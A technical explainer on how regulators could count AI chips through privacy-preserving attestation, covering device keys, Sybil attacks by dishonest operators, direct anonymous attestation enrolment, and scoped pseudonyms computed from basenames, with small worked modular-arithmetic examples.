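# Counting Distinct AI Chips Without Identifying Them: Pseudonyms, Basenames and Epochs

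## Why counting chips requires some linkage

AI chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run large AI models. Many proposals for verifying rules on AI start with these chips. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the usual reasons, which are that computing power is a good proxy for what an AI system can do and that a small group of companies makes the hardware. An operator declares how many chips it runs and what it uses them for, and an inspector checks the declaration.

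An inspector who counts chips over a network has to tell 1,000 chips from 600 chips that answer more than once. Identifying every chip solves the problem, but it lets the inspector track each one for its working life. Cryptographers have developed a compromise in the older fields of trusted computing and anonymous credentials. No published proposal appears to work out this compromise for AI chips, so its use for counting them is an inference from those fields.

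### How a chip attests

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself, which a remote party can check. The remote party is the verifier, here usually a regulator or inspector. The exchange runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a long random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip measures its own state by computing hashes, which are short fingerprints, of its firmware and settings.
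3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together, using a private key that stays inside the hardware.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record one good answer and send it again every month, long after selling the chip.

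A valid signature shows only that somebody holds the right private key. The verifier also relies on the manufacturer's certificates for assurance that the key sits in a real chip. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this works on the H100, a data-centre GPU for which NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications. The certificates form a chain of five, with NVIDIA's root certificate at the top and the certificate for the GPU's own identity key near the bottom. The identity key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs a report containing 64 measurement records. The verifier checks every link in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates before reading the report.

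NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns, including the hardware model, the driver version, whether secure boot is on, whether the nonce matched, and an identifier for the GPU. The list doesn't include the GPU's owner or location. A genuine chip in another building, or one on loan from another company, can produce a valid answer if somebody relays the challenge to it.

### Device keys give an exact count and a permanent trail

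Suppose an operator bought 1,000 chips, secretly sold 400 of them, and now tells a regulator that it still runs 1,000 compliant chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Gloria Z assumes for one GPU, the 400 missing chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. That total is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

With today's hardware, the regulator would catch the lie easily. NVIDIA gives each H100 a unique key pair (ECC-384, a kind of elliptic-curve key), burns the private key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for the public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, its Blackwell GPUs also carry a private signing key fused at manufacture, and the whole attestation chain depends on it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and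 Hopper GPUs*, likewise describe a fused key as the basis of a GPU's identity in both generations. For the Vera Rubin generation, Nertney and Gilson (2026) describe a move towards attesting a rack of dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. They also report that it is still a challenge to tie separate components together securely, so that nobody can relay or substitute them. If a rack were attested as a unit, a regulator would have to decide whether it was counting racks or chips.

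The documentation for Intel's attestation service (Intel, 2026) includes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs that all received the same nonce, in which each GPU has its own entry and identifier. One request covers at most eight GPUs, so the operator in the example would have to submit 125 requests to account for 1,000 chips. The regulator would then remove the repeated identifiers and find 600 distinct ones.

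The same list is also a tracking record. A fused key cannot change, and the certificate chain in Intel's sample expires on 31 December 9999. A regulator that compares its January and June lists learns which chips arrived, which left and which moved between sites. If another operator's list contains some of the missing identifiers, the regulator learns who bought those chips. Two agencies can merge their lists in the same way. NVIDIA could see part of this too, because each check for revoked certificates reveals to its service which certificates somebody is examining.

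An agency that hunts smuggled chips needs a register of individual devices, and device keys work well for this. But a company might not want an inspector to be able to reconstruct its purchases, resales and cluster layouts, and a state might refuse to give a rival state such a record. If the rule concerns only the number of compliant chips, device keys reveal far more than the rule requires.

### Unlinkable signatures give no count

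At the other extreme, every certified chip can sign so that the verifier learns only that some certified chip signed. If the scheme is fully unlinkable, nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip.

If signatures are unlinkable, the operator with 600 chips can pass the inspection. It receives 1,000 challenges, has 200 chips answer once and 400 answer twice, and returns 1,000 valid signatures with fresh nonces and correct measurements. Given enough time, a single chip could answer every challenge. The regulator cannot detect this by sending more challenges or improving its analysis, because answers from 600 chips look the same as answers from 1,000.

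A system close to this extreme already exists, though it serves another purpose. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let chip designers see how GPUs perform on customers' real workloads without revealing what any customer runs. Software on each machine measures one in every 10,000 of the small programs that run on the GPU and gathers the results into a histogram. It encrypts the histogram and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. Each report uses a new Tor connection (a "circuit") so that the receiving server cannot link two reports from one sender. The server adds up the encrypted histograms without being able to read them, and the designers decrypt only the totals. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues ran the system on 32 real GPUs and simulated a fleet of 100,000.

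In the simulated fleet, each GPU reports about once every 3,000 seconds, so the server receives roughly 33 reports a second. The server cannot work out the number of GPUs from that rate alone, because 60,000 GPUs reporting every 1,800 seconds would send just as many. This hardly matters for Penrose, whose designers want to know the shape of a distribution and assume that clients follow the protocol. A regulator cannot make that assumption about an operator with a reason to exaggerate.

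McDougall and colleagues accept that malicious users could submit false histograms, and they name several possible additions. The H100 could sign the data with its device key, for example, or use anonymous attestation, which shows that a chip is genuine without showing which chip it is. The paper does not compare how these would affect a count. Device signatures would undo the anonymity that Tor provides, because every report would carry the certificate of a particular GPU. Anonymous attestation would keep the anonymity and exclude reports that did not come from a real GPU, but a fully unlinkable form would still let one GPU report ten times.

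Computer scientists call this fraud, in which one party poses as many, a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed it in peer-to-peer networks, which guard against faulty computers by relying on several at once. This safeguard fails if the several computers are really one. Douceur showed that without a logically centralised authority the attack is always possible, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination". He proposed that a trusted agency certify identities.

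A regulator could try to use that exception by giving all 1,000 claimed chips a task at the same instant, each heavy enough to occupy one chip until the deadline. The operator's 600 chips would then finish only 600 tasks. Gloria Z mentions a related probe, in which a GPU must quickly compute something from data that it is supposed to have in its memory. But such a test can count chips only if they all work at a known speed. Otherwise, a few faster chips will pass for many slower ones. The test also has to interrupt paying work across the whole fleet at once, and across several fleets if operators can lend each other capacity. It could be useful as a surprise inspection, but Douceur's first remedy looks more practical for routine counting, particularly since AI chips already have a certifying authority, their manufacturer.

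### Linkage within a scope

To count chips, the regulator does not need to know which chip is which. It only has to notice when a chip turns up for the second time in the same count. Signature schemes with controlled linkability make this possible. Two attestations are linkable if a verifier can tell that they came from the same chip, and in these schemes they are linkable inside a chosen scope and nowhere else. A scope might combine one verifier, one purpose and one period: the national regulator's compliance count for the first quarter of 2027, for instance. The chip adds to each attestation a pseudonym, a value that depends on the chip and on the scope. Two requirements follow:

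- **One appearance per scope.** A chip always produces the same pseudonym within a scope, and different chips produce different pseudonyms, so no chip can appear twice under two names.
- **No joining of scopes.** Nobody who sees a pseudonym from one scope and a pseudonym from another can tell, better than by guessing, whether they belong to the same chip.

Let J(i, s) be the pseudonym of chip i in scope s. The first requirement is that J(i, s) never changes and that different chips have different pseudonyms within a scope, except with negligible probability. The second is that, for two different scopes s and t, no feasible computation on J(i, s) and J(k, t) reveals whether i = k. The count for scope s is the number of distinct pseudonyms that arrive with valid attestations in that scope.

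The operator's 1,000 answers now contain 600 different pseudonyms, so the regulator can see the 400 repeats. In the next quarter it receives 600 new pseudonyms, none of which match the old list. It can establish that there are still 600 chips but not that they are the same ones, so the count will not show whether the operator has replaced 50 of them. Which rules about chip numbers can be enforced without that information is a separate question.

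A scope that covers every verifier and never ends lets verifiers track a chip for life, as they could with its device key, while a new scope for every challenge makes all the answers unlinkable, so the chips can't be counted. Whoever sets the scope therefore decides how much tracking takes place. Counting also requires each chip to hold exactly one certified secret, since a chip with two could produce two pseudonyms in the same scope and be counted twice.

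The idea of using a separate name for each relationship goes back to the cryptographer David Chaum, who applied it to people. *Security without Identification* (1985) warned of a "dossier society" in which computers could infer people's habits and associations from the records that organisations exchange. Chaum's remedy, described in *New Paradigm for Individuals in Information Age*, is for a person to give each organisation a different pseudonym, which a computer the size of a credit card creates and stores. The organisations then lack the information needed to link their records. An article in Scientific American adds that the pseudonyms would be "definitively verifiable", so that privacy would not enable fraud. In a count of chips, the verifier corresponds to the organisation and the chip to the card.

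Chaum pointed out that it is very hard to convince anyone that all copies of a record are gone, so a regulator that counted with device keys could not easily reassure people by promising to delete the list afterwards. Having a third party do the count and pass on only the total would help little, because the third party would hold the full list and the regulator would have to take its total on trust. The channels for such an arrangement do exist, since Intel already forwards GPU evidence to an NVIDIA service for checking. With controlled linkability, the regulator can do the counting itself, and there is no list of identities to delete.

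### The mathematical tools

The first tool is a group in which powers are easy to compute and hard to undo. A group is a set of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them to get another element of the set. (It has to satisfy a few further conditions, such as allowing division.) For a small example, take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18, and after every multiplication keep only the remainder on division by 23. The powers of 2 then run

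2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

and start again. It is easy to compute that 2⁷ is 13. To get from 13 back to the exponent 7, one has to search, as the powers jump about without any obvious order.

With eleven elements, the search takes seconds. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements or more, often built from elliptic curves. In such a group, a computer can raise an element to a given power with a few hundred multiplications, but the best known methods for recovering the exponent on ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A large quantum computer could recover it far faster. The exponent can therefore serve as a secret and the resulting power as a public value, as in the H100's identity key.

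Controlled linkability needs a somewhat stronger assumption, the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Under this assumption, if two elements whose relation to each other nobody knows are each raised to a secret power, an observer who sees the results cannot tell whether the two exponents were the same. One chip secret can therefore produce many pseudonyms that look unrelated.

The second tool, hashing into the group, supplies those elements. An ordinary hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length, and always gives the same string for the same text. Hashing into a group does the same but produces a group element. Anyone can therefore turn the public name of a scope into an element, which the chip then raises to the power of its secret to get its pseudonym. The method has to hide how the elements for different scopes are related. If somebody knew that the element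 for the second quarter was the fifth power of the element for the first, they could raise a chip's first-quarter pseudonym to the fifth power to get its second-quarter pseudonym. They could then link the chip's pseudonyms across the two quarters without learning its secret.

The third tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The classic example is a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, which also works in the small group above. A prover has the secret exponent f = 7 and has published y = 2⁷ = 13. She wants to show that she knows f without disclosing it.

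1. She picks a random number r, say 4, and sends a = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 3.
3. She sends s = r + c·f = 4 + 21 = 25. Since the powers repeat every eleven steps, 25 counts as 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals a·yᶜ. The left side is 2³ = 8. The right side is 16·13³, which also leaves 8 on division by 23.

The proof is convincing because someone who does not know f can prepare for at most one challenge. Anyone who could answer two different challenges, c and c′, for the same a could subtract one answer from the other to get s − s′ = (c − c′)·f, and then solve for f. A cheater therefore has at most a one in eleven chance of receiving the challenge he prepared for, and in a full-sized group the chance is negligible. The verifier learns nothing about f, because he could have written the whole exchange himself by picking s and c first and then calculating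 the a that fits. In every genuine exchange, the random r hides f.

A chip can also run the protocol without waiting for the verifier's challenge. It computes c as a hash of a and the message it is signing, including the verifier's nonce, and the proof becomes a signature on that message.

The amount of computation a zero-knowledge proof takes depends on the statement, and large statements are slow to prove. Gloria Z notes that proving which AI model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, and McDougall and colleagues judged proofs about the contents of their histograms too computationally demanding. Proving knowledge of an exponent takes much less work, since the prover computes one power and the verifier two. A somewhat longer proof of the same kind can show that an issuer has certified the exponent behind a pseudonym, without revealing the exponent or the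 certificate.

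## Giving each chip exactly one certified secret

Counting pseudonyms gives the right number of chips only if each chip holds exactly one secret number, f, and no two chips share the same secret. A party called the issuer has to make sure of this before the first count. The issuer checks that a chip is real and then signs its secret, and this signature is the chip's credential.

Direct anonymous attestation (DAA) provides a well-documented way to do this. This family of signature schemes began with a 2004 paper by Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen, who designed it for the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in many PCs. A GPU could enrol in much the same way, since it already has the device key the procedure depends on.

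### Enrolment step by step

Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, sets out the enrolment protocol. With a GPU in the TPM's place and a limit of one credential per chip, it would run like this:

1. The chip picks a random secret f, which never leaves the hardware.
2. It computes two values from f and sends them to the issuer. One is a commitment U, which fixes the secret without revealing it. The other is a pseudonym N, which the chip uses only with this issuer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that both contain the same f.
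3. The issuer encrypts a random number with the public half of the chip's device key. The chip decrypts it and returns a hash of that number and U, which shows that U comes from the chip with that device key.
4. The issuer checks that the manufacturer has certified the device key, that N does not match any secret on a list of leaked ones, and that the device key has not enrolled before.
5. The issuer signs the secret hidden in U, sends the chip its credential, and enters the device key and N in a register.

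DAA does not limit each device to one credential. Camenisch remarks only that the issuer "might not want to grant too many credentials to the same TPM". To count chips, the issuer must grant each chip no more than one credential.

The small group of remainders modulo 23 shows how a commitment works. Suppose the chip's secret is 7. The chip picks a random blinding number, say 5, and sends U = 2⁷·3⁵, which leaves remainder 8. The issuer cannot work back to 7, because 2⁴·3⁴ also leaves 8, and every other possible secret has some blinding number that gives 8 as well. The chip also cannot later claim to have committed to 4, because it would need to know which power of 2 gives 3, and nobody can find that out in a full-sized group.

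DAA's original version does the same with remainders modulo n, a very large number whose two prime factors only the issuer knows. The issuer publishes n and three further numbers, R, S and Z. The chip picks a blinding number u and sends U = Rᶠ·Sᵘ. The issuer then picks a prime e and a random number w, and computes A as the e-th root of Z/(U·Sʷ), which is feasible only for someone who knows the factors of n. The chip sets v = u + w and now has three numbers, A, e and v, that fit the equation

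Aᵉ · Rᶠ · Sᵛ = Z (modulo n).

These three numbers are its credential. In Camenisch's example, the secret f has 208 bits. If 100 million chips generate their secrets with sound random number generators, the chance that any two secrets match is below one in 10⁴⁶.

Step 3 requires that a chip attest only to commitments it made itself. Otherwise an operator could generate 1,000 secrets in ordinary software, have 1,000 chips attest to the commitments, sell 400 of the chips and keep all the secrets. Today's GPU attestation does not prevent this. A GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, so if an operator submitted a commitment as the nonce, the signature would show that the chip had received the commitment but not that the chip held the secret. The GPU would need firmware that creates the secret and labels the commitment as made on that GPU.

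The security argument for this protocol requires the issuer to enrol chips one at a time or in small batches of perhaps 20 to 30, finishing each batch before starting the next. A fleet of 1,000 chips would need 34 to 50 batches. Camenisch describes changes that lift the restriction, but they require more code inside the chip.

### Why the issuer cannot recognise the chip later

The issuer learns which device keys have enrolled and when. If the issuer is the manufacturer and enrols each chip in the factory, it learns little new. Enrolment at a customer's data centre reveals more, because the issuer also learns which operator held which chips on that date.

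The register does not help the issuer to identify the chip behind a later pseudonym. When the chip attests, it multiplies A by a random power of S and adjusts v to match. The new numbers still fit the equation, but the new A looks random to everyone else. The chip sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of e, f and v that fit. Even if the regulator hands over every attestation it has received, the issuer finds nothing in them that it can match with a credential it granted. (It must also prove during enrolment that it computed A correctly, so that it cannot hide a marker there.)

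The pseudonyms do not match either. N and the pseudonym that the regulator receives are powers of different group elements, and under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, no one can feasibly tell that both have the exponent f without knowing f.

Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found a case in which the original scheme lost this protection. The scheme derived a group element from each party's basename, a public text, and did so in the same way for issuers and verifiers. If one organisation did both jobs under a single basename, the chip gave it the same pseudonym when it enrolled and when it later attested, so the organisation could look the chip up in its own records. A national agency that both enrolled and counted chips could easily end up in this position. The chip can prevent the match by putting a 0 in front of the basename when it enrols and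 a 1 when it attests, so that the two elements differ. Their later paper, *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, repaired the protocol and showed that the repaired version is secure in a model that treats the underlying cryptography as perfect.

### The older Privacy CA

Before DAA, the industry group that standardises TPMs relied on a privacy certification authority (Privacy CA), which held a list of the device keys of all valid TPMs. To deal with a verifier, a TPM generated a new key pair and sent the public key to the Privacy CA, using its device key to show that the new key came from it. The Privacy CA checked the device key against its list and certified the new key. The TPM then used the new key with the verifier, who never saw the device key.

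A Privacy CA could support an accurate count of AI chips by certifying one new key per chip for each scope, so that the regulator could count the keys. But the Privacy CA has to take part whenever a chip needs a new key. If two agencies each count 1,000 chips every quarter, with a new scope each time, it must issue 8,000 certificates a year. A DAA issuer enrols the 1,000 chips once, and the chips then compute the 8,000 pseudonyms themselves. Camenisch adds that a Privacy CA has to be highly available yet as secure as an authority that normally works offline.

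The larger drawback is that the Privacy CA knows which device key each new key corresponds to. If it colludes with the regulator or its records leak, the regulator can identify every chip it has counted. A DAA issuer has no such records. But both have to enrol chips honestly, so DAA makes the count more private but not more accurate.

### Letting the issuer add to the secret

In the protocol Camenisch describes, the chip alone chooses f. A faulty random number generator could therefore give two chips the same secret, and a thief who learned one chip's secret could enrol another device with it. The issuer can catch both problems by comparing N across all the chips it has enrolled, because equal secrets give equal values of N.

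Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, take another route. Their Internet-Draft, a work in progress dated June 2026, adds pseudonyms to BBS signatures, a scheme that takes its name from the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. The issuer, or "signer" in the draft, contributes to each secret without learning it:

1. The chip picks its own part of the secret, a, and sends a commitment to it, with a proof that it formed the commitment correctly.
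2. The issuer checks the proof, picks a number s, and adds s to the hidden a by changing the commitment.
3. The issuer signs the changed commitment and sends the chip the signature and s.
4. The chip checks the signature and computes its secret, f = a + s.

In the small group, the chip's commitment to a = 7 was 8. If the issuer picks s = 3, it multiplies 8 by 2³, which gives 18. This equals 2¹⁰·3⁵, a commitment to 10 with the same blinding number. The issuer has signed the secret 10 but knows only its own contribution, 3. Because the chip commits to a before it receives s, it cannot choose the sum a + s.

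Suppose a thief learns that a = 7 and tries to enrol another device with it. The issuer picks a new s, say 9, and the other device ends up with 7 + 9 = 16, which counts as 5. Its pseudonyms are unrelated to the first chip's. This works only if the issuer uses a different s for each chip, as Kalos and Bernstein recommend. Using a different s also separates two chips whose faulty generators picked the same a, but it doesn't help if someone extracts both the finished secret and the credential from an enrolled chip.

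The draft also lets a chip hold several secret numbers and combine them all in each pseudonym, which gives some protection against quantum computers. If the chip could leave one out, it could create a second pseudonym in the same scope. The issuer therefore also signs how many secrets the chip has, and the verifier checks that the chip has used all of them.

### Repairs and replacements

A chip can lose its credential without losing its secret. In DAA, the TPM stores f while the host computer stores A and e, so a failed disk might destroy part of the credential. The issuer can safely grant a new credential for the same f, because the chip computes the same pseudonyms with either one. Camenisch advises the issuer to do so whenever it recognises an N that it has already accepted.

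Under the BBS draft, the issuer can reuse a chip's s so that the chip keeps its pseudonyms. This reproduces the old secret only if the chip also commits to the same a, and the signing procedure doesn't compare the new commitment with the old one. A dishonest operator could therefore commit to a different a at reissue and obtain a second secret. An issuer enrolling chips for a count could prevent this by storing each chip's original commitment and signing it again.

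Sometimes a repair erases f itself, and nobody else has a copy. The chip could recompute f if it had derived it from a permanent internal seed and the issuer's public key. (Smyth and colleagues note that a TPM's secret incorporates that key.) Without such a seed, the chip needs a new secret, and a chip that gets one partway through an epoch can be counted twice. An epoch is the period for which one set of pseudonyms stays in use, for example a quarter. Suppose that 30 of an operator's 600 chips answer in January, go for repair, and return in February with new secrets. When they answer again, the regulator counts 630 chips. The count falls back to 600 in the next epoch, provided that the repair really destroyed the old secrets. If the operator has kept them in use somewhere, every later count also includes 30 false chips.

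The issuer could date a fresh credential so that it becomes valid only in the next epoch. This prevents the double count, but a chip sent for repair before it answered would go uncounted until that epoch begins. Replacing a broken GPU with a new one raises the same problem. Both chips are genuine, each has its own device key, and both may have answered in the same quarter even though the operator never ran them at the same time.

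### How failures change the count

The operator in the running example has 600 chips and claims 1,000. If 400 of the chips could enrol twice, with a different secret each time, the regulator would see 1,000 pseudonyms and believe the claim. Smyth and colleagues mention that ordinary DAA lets a host obtain several keys from one issuer by enrolling several times. The register of device keys has to prevent repeat enrolment. An issuer with several enrolment offices would need a single register that every office updates immediately, or a chip could enrol at two offices on the same morning.

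Copying a secret instead lowers the count. If 40 of the 600 chips carry the same secret, they share one pseudonym and the count falls to 561, which would help an operator that must stay below a limit. The regulator may notice that one pseudonym keeps turning up, but it cannot tell 40 chips with a shared secret from one chip that answers 40 times. Copying can also conceal a sale, because an operator that extracts the secrets and credentials of 400 chips before selling them can keep answering for them. Once a secret becomes public, anyone can compute its pseudonym in a given scope and reject it, but an operator that has extracted secrets for its own use has no reason to publish them. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach observe in *Mind the Gap* that attestations show what code is running but not where, so another machine can present an attestation that isn't bound to the machine it came from.

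A dishonest issuer can do the most damage. It can invent a secret, sign it, and let a computer with no AI chip answer as though it had one. The credential is valid, so no verifier can detect the fraud from a single attestation, and the issuer can create any number of false chips this way. Kalos and Bernstein state their protections against impersonation and Sybil attacks only for an honest issuer. An auditor could compare the issuer's register with the manufacturer's production records, but this would miss any credential that the issuer had left out of the register. If all chips answered in one common scope and the regulator found more pseudonyms than the register had entries, some credentials would have to be false. A smaller total would not rule out false credentials, because false chips could be standing in for real ones that did not answer. Dividing the issuer's signing key between organisations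 that distrust each other might help, since none of them could sign alone.

The issuer's power also depends on who creates the secrets. In Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), Intel's variant of DAA, the issuer can generate the devices' private keys itself, in bulk, according to Intel's documentation. An issuer that secretly kept copies could identify every chip by computing its pseudonyms, and could also answer in its place. Blind enrolment avoids this because the issuer never has the whole secret.

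A chip can also be counted twice if there are several issuers, even when all of them are honest. If it enrols with both its manufacturer and a national agency, it receives two secrets, and nobody can link the pseudonyms computed from one to those computed from the other. A regulator that accepts both kinds of credential and sees 600 pseudonyms under each issuer may be counting anywhere from 600 to 1,200 chips. The draft by Kalos and Bernstein likewise assures unique secrets only for each signer separately. The regulator could accept only one issuer per count, or accept several manufacturers as long as each enrols only its own products. Otherwise the issuers would have to compare their registers and refuse any device key already enrolled elsewhere. This would show each issuer which chips the others had enrolled, but not which pseudonyms those chips use.

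### What counts as one chip

The issuer enrols device keys, so anything with its own device key counts as one unit. Brickell and Li (2009), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, mention a graphics chip, a processor package, a TPM and a smart card as devices that might need to prove they are genuine. These units don't always match a rule's definition of a chip.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, combine two large dies in one package that works as a single GPU. If the package has one device key, it receives one secret and counts once. If a manufacturer gave each die its own key, 600 packages would count as 1,200 unless the issuer knew which dies belonged together. A server with eight separately keyed GPUs needs eight enrolments. Enrolling the server's TPM instead would give one pseudonym per server, whether it held eight GPUs or two. Customers can divide a GPU into virtual parts and rent them out separately,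 but these parts share a device key and should not receive their own credentials.

The rule and the enrolment policy therefore have to use the same definition, and the number of chips may still be a poor measure of computing power if the models differ. BBS signatures partly solve this, because one signature can cover several pieces of information and the holder chooses which to disclose. The issuer could sign each chip's model along with its secret, and the regulator could then count each model separately. But if an operator has only three chips of a rare model, disclosing the model comes close to identifying them.

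### Enrolment in practice

Intel has shown that a manufacturer can enrol devices in very large numbers. By early 2016 it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys, and Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security* put the number of credentials since 2008 at more than 2.5 billion. Both figures are far larger than the number of AI chips in the world's data centres. But Intel used EPID to prove that devices were genuine, not to count them, so its experience does not show that anyone can keep an exact count.

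Intel has since moved away from EPID in its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run programs in protected areas of memory. It closed the EPID attestation service for SGX on 2 April 2025, and its newer SGX products support only attestation with ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. On a 2022 support page, Intel explains that data-centre customers had already switched because ordinary signatures gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. In another document, Intel mentions networks that cannot reach an internet service while running, customers who do not want to leave decisions about trust to third parties, and environments whose requirements conflict with EPID's privacy.

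Most of these objections concern the online service, not the cryptography. A regulator can check DAA signatures itself with the issuer's public key. But data centre operators evidently saw little value in anonymity when checking machines for their own purposes, though they may see more when a government does the checking. Even so, a GPU manufacturer would have to add anonymous attestation for government checks and could not count on existing demand.

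A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes the issuer's role. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2025) calls joining "essentially an enrollment protocol". During enrolment the issuer acts both as a verifier, examining the device's evidence, and as the party that relies on the result, deciding whether to grant a credential. Afterwards it vouches for the whole group of devices through a single public key, which replaces the certificates of individual devices. The issuer could be an independent service, like a Privacy CA, or the manufacturer. It grants credentials according to its own policy, which is where a limit of one per chip would belong. The draft requires a group large enough to keep its members anonymous but does not specify how to define the group.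 Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) published the latest revision on 2 March 2026. It expired on 3 September, during the working group's last call for comments.

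## How a basename turns a secret into a pseudonym

After enrolment, a chip holds a secret f and the issuer's credential for it. To take part in a count, it also needs a basename, the public text that fixes the scope of linkage. The regulator in the running example might use "national compliance count, first quarter of 2027". Every chip in the count gets exactly the same text and computes its pseudonym from the formula

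J = H(bsn)ᶠ,

where bsn is the basename and H is a hash function that turns text into a group element. One attestation runs as follows:

1. The regulator sends the chip the basename and a fresh nonce.
2. The chip hashes the basename and raises the result to the power f, which gives J.
3. The chip signs the nonce and its measurements. The signature is a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer has certified the chip's secret and that the same secret is the exponent in J.
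4. The regulator hashes the basename itself, checks the proof and the measurements, and adds J to its list.

The count is the number of different values on the list. If J is already there, the new attestation cannot change the count, so the regulator can skip checking its proof. The regulator must compute H(bsn) itself in step 4, because a chip that could substitute another group element could use a new pseudonym for every answer.

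### A count of two chips

The group of eleven remainders modulo 23 is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose that H turns basename A into 4 and basename B into 9, and that one chip has the secret 3 and another the secret 6. Their pseudonyms are:

| Chip | Under basename A | Under basename B |
|---|---|---|
| f = 3 | 4³ = 18 | 9³ = 16 |
| f = 6 | 4⁶ = 2 | 9⁶ = 3 |

The operator answers five challenges under basename A, using the first chip three times and the second chip twice. The regulator receives 18, 2, 18, 18 and 2, finds two different values and counts two chips. In the next period it uses basename B, receives 16 and 3, neither of which appeared under basename A, and again counts two chips.

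Chips with different secrets never share a pseudonym under these basenames, because eleven is prime and so the first eleven powers of any element except 1 are all different. If a basename hashed to 1, every chip would have the pseudonym 1 and the fleet would count as a single chip. The chance of this is one in eleven here and negligible in a full-sized group, but Kalos and Bernstein still have the chip stop with an error if its pseudonym is the group's equivalent of 1.

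### Proving that the pseudonym is correct

A dishonest chip could send any number as its pseudonym J, so the regulator needs proof that J was computed from the certified secret. Schnorr's protocol, described earlier, proves knowledge of one exponent. Camenisch explains how to extend it to show that two values have the same exponent, by having the prover use the same random number and the same response for both.

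Suppose for the moment that the issuer certified the first chip by signing the public value y = 2³ = 8. The chip has to show that the same exponent gives 8 from 2 and 18 from 4.

1. Commitment: the chip picks a random number r = 5 and sends 2⁵ = 9 and 4⁵ = 12.
2. Challenge: the regulator replies with c = 4.
3. Response: the chip sends s = r + c·f = 5 + 12 = 17, which counts as 6 because the powers repeat every eleven steps.
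4. Check: the regulator confirms that 2⁶ equals 9·8⁴ (both leave 18) and that 4⁶ equals 12·18⁴ (both leave 2).

A real chip cannot show y, because y would be the same in every count and would identify the chip just as its device key does. Instead, the chip proves that its secret fits a credential that it keeps hidden. In the 2004 scheme by Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, the credential is the three numbers A, e and v from enrolment, which fit Aᵉ·Rᶠ·Sᵛ = Z. The chip randomises A, then picks three random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃ to mask e, f and v. Leaving out some technical checks, its commitments are

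t₁ = A^r₁ · R^r₂ · S^r₃ and t₂ = H(bsn)^r₂.

For a challenge c, it responds with s₁ = r₁ + c·e, s₂ = r₂ + c·f and s₃ = r₃ + c·v. The regulator then checks that

A^s₁ · R^s₂ · S^s₃ = t₁·Zᶜ and H(bsn)^s₂ = t₂·Jᶜ.

Because the response s₂ appears in both equations, the pseudonym and the credential must use the same exponent. The first equation holds modulo the issuer's large number n. Only the issuer knows how many steps it takes for powers modulo n to repeat, so the chip cannot shorten its responses as it did in the small example, where 17 became 6. The chip must therefore pick masks long enough to hide the secrets without this shortening, with about 80 bits to spare.

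As in Schnorr's protocol, the chip can replace the regulator's challenge with a hash, c, here computed from the commitments, J, the basename, the nonce and the measurements. The chip sends only c and the responses. The regulator solves the two equations for the commitments, recomputes the hash and checks that it equals c. (In the small example, 4⁶ divided by 18⁴ gives the commitment 12.) Because the hash includes J and the basename, nobody can attach a finished proof to a different pseudonym or use it in a different count.

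### Why a chip has only one pseudonym per basename

The basename determines H(bsn) and the credential determines f, and together these values determine J. To be counted twice under the same basename, a chip would therefore have to prove a false statement.

Suppose the chip with f = 3 has already sent 18 under basename A and now claims the pseudonym 2, which belongs to f = 6. It commits to 2ʳ and 4^q, with any r and q it chooses. The credential check requires the response r + 3c, and the pseudonym check requires q + 6c. A single response can satisfy both only if r − q = 3c, which is true for one challenge in eleven. When the challenge is a hash, the chip can keep trying new commitments until one works. That is quick in this group but would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts in a full-sized one.

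The regulator also has to check that J belongs to the group. Suppose the chip goes through the exchange above but sends 5 instead of 18. Because 5 and 18 add up to 23, 5 is the same as −18, and 5⁴ equals 18⁴. With the challenge 4, the proof passes. The same trick works for every even challenge, so a chip could soon get both 18 and 5 onto the list and be counted twice. But 5 is not one of the eleven elements of the group, so a regulator that checks for membership will reject it. In the procedure that Kalos and Bernstein specify, decoding a received pseudonym returns an error if the value does not represent a valid group element.

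### Why nobody can match pseudonyms from different basenames

In the small group, the regulator can work out that 18 and 16 came from the same chip. It computes the powers of 4 until it reaches 18, finds that the secret is 3, and checks that 9³ is 16. In a full-sized group, that search is infeasible.

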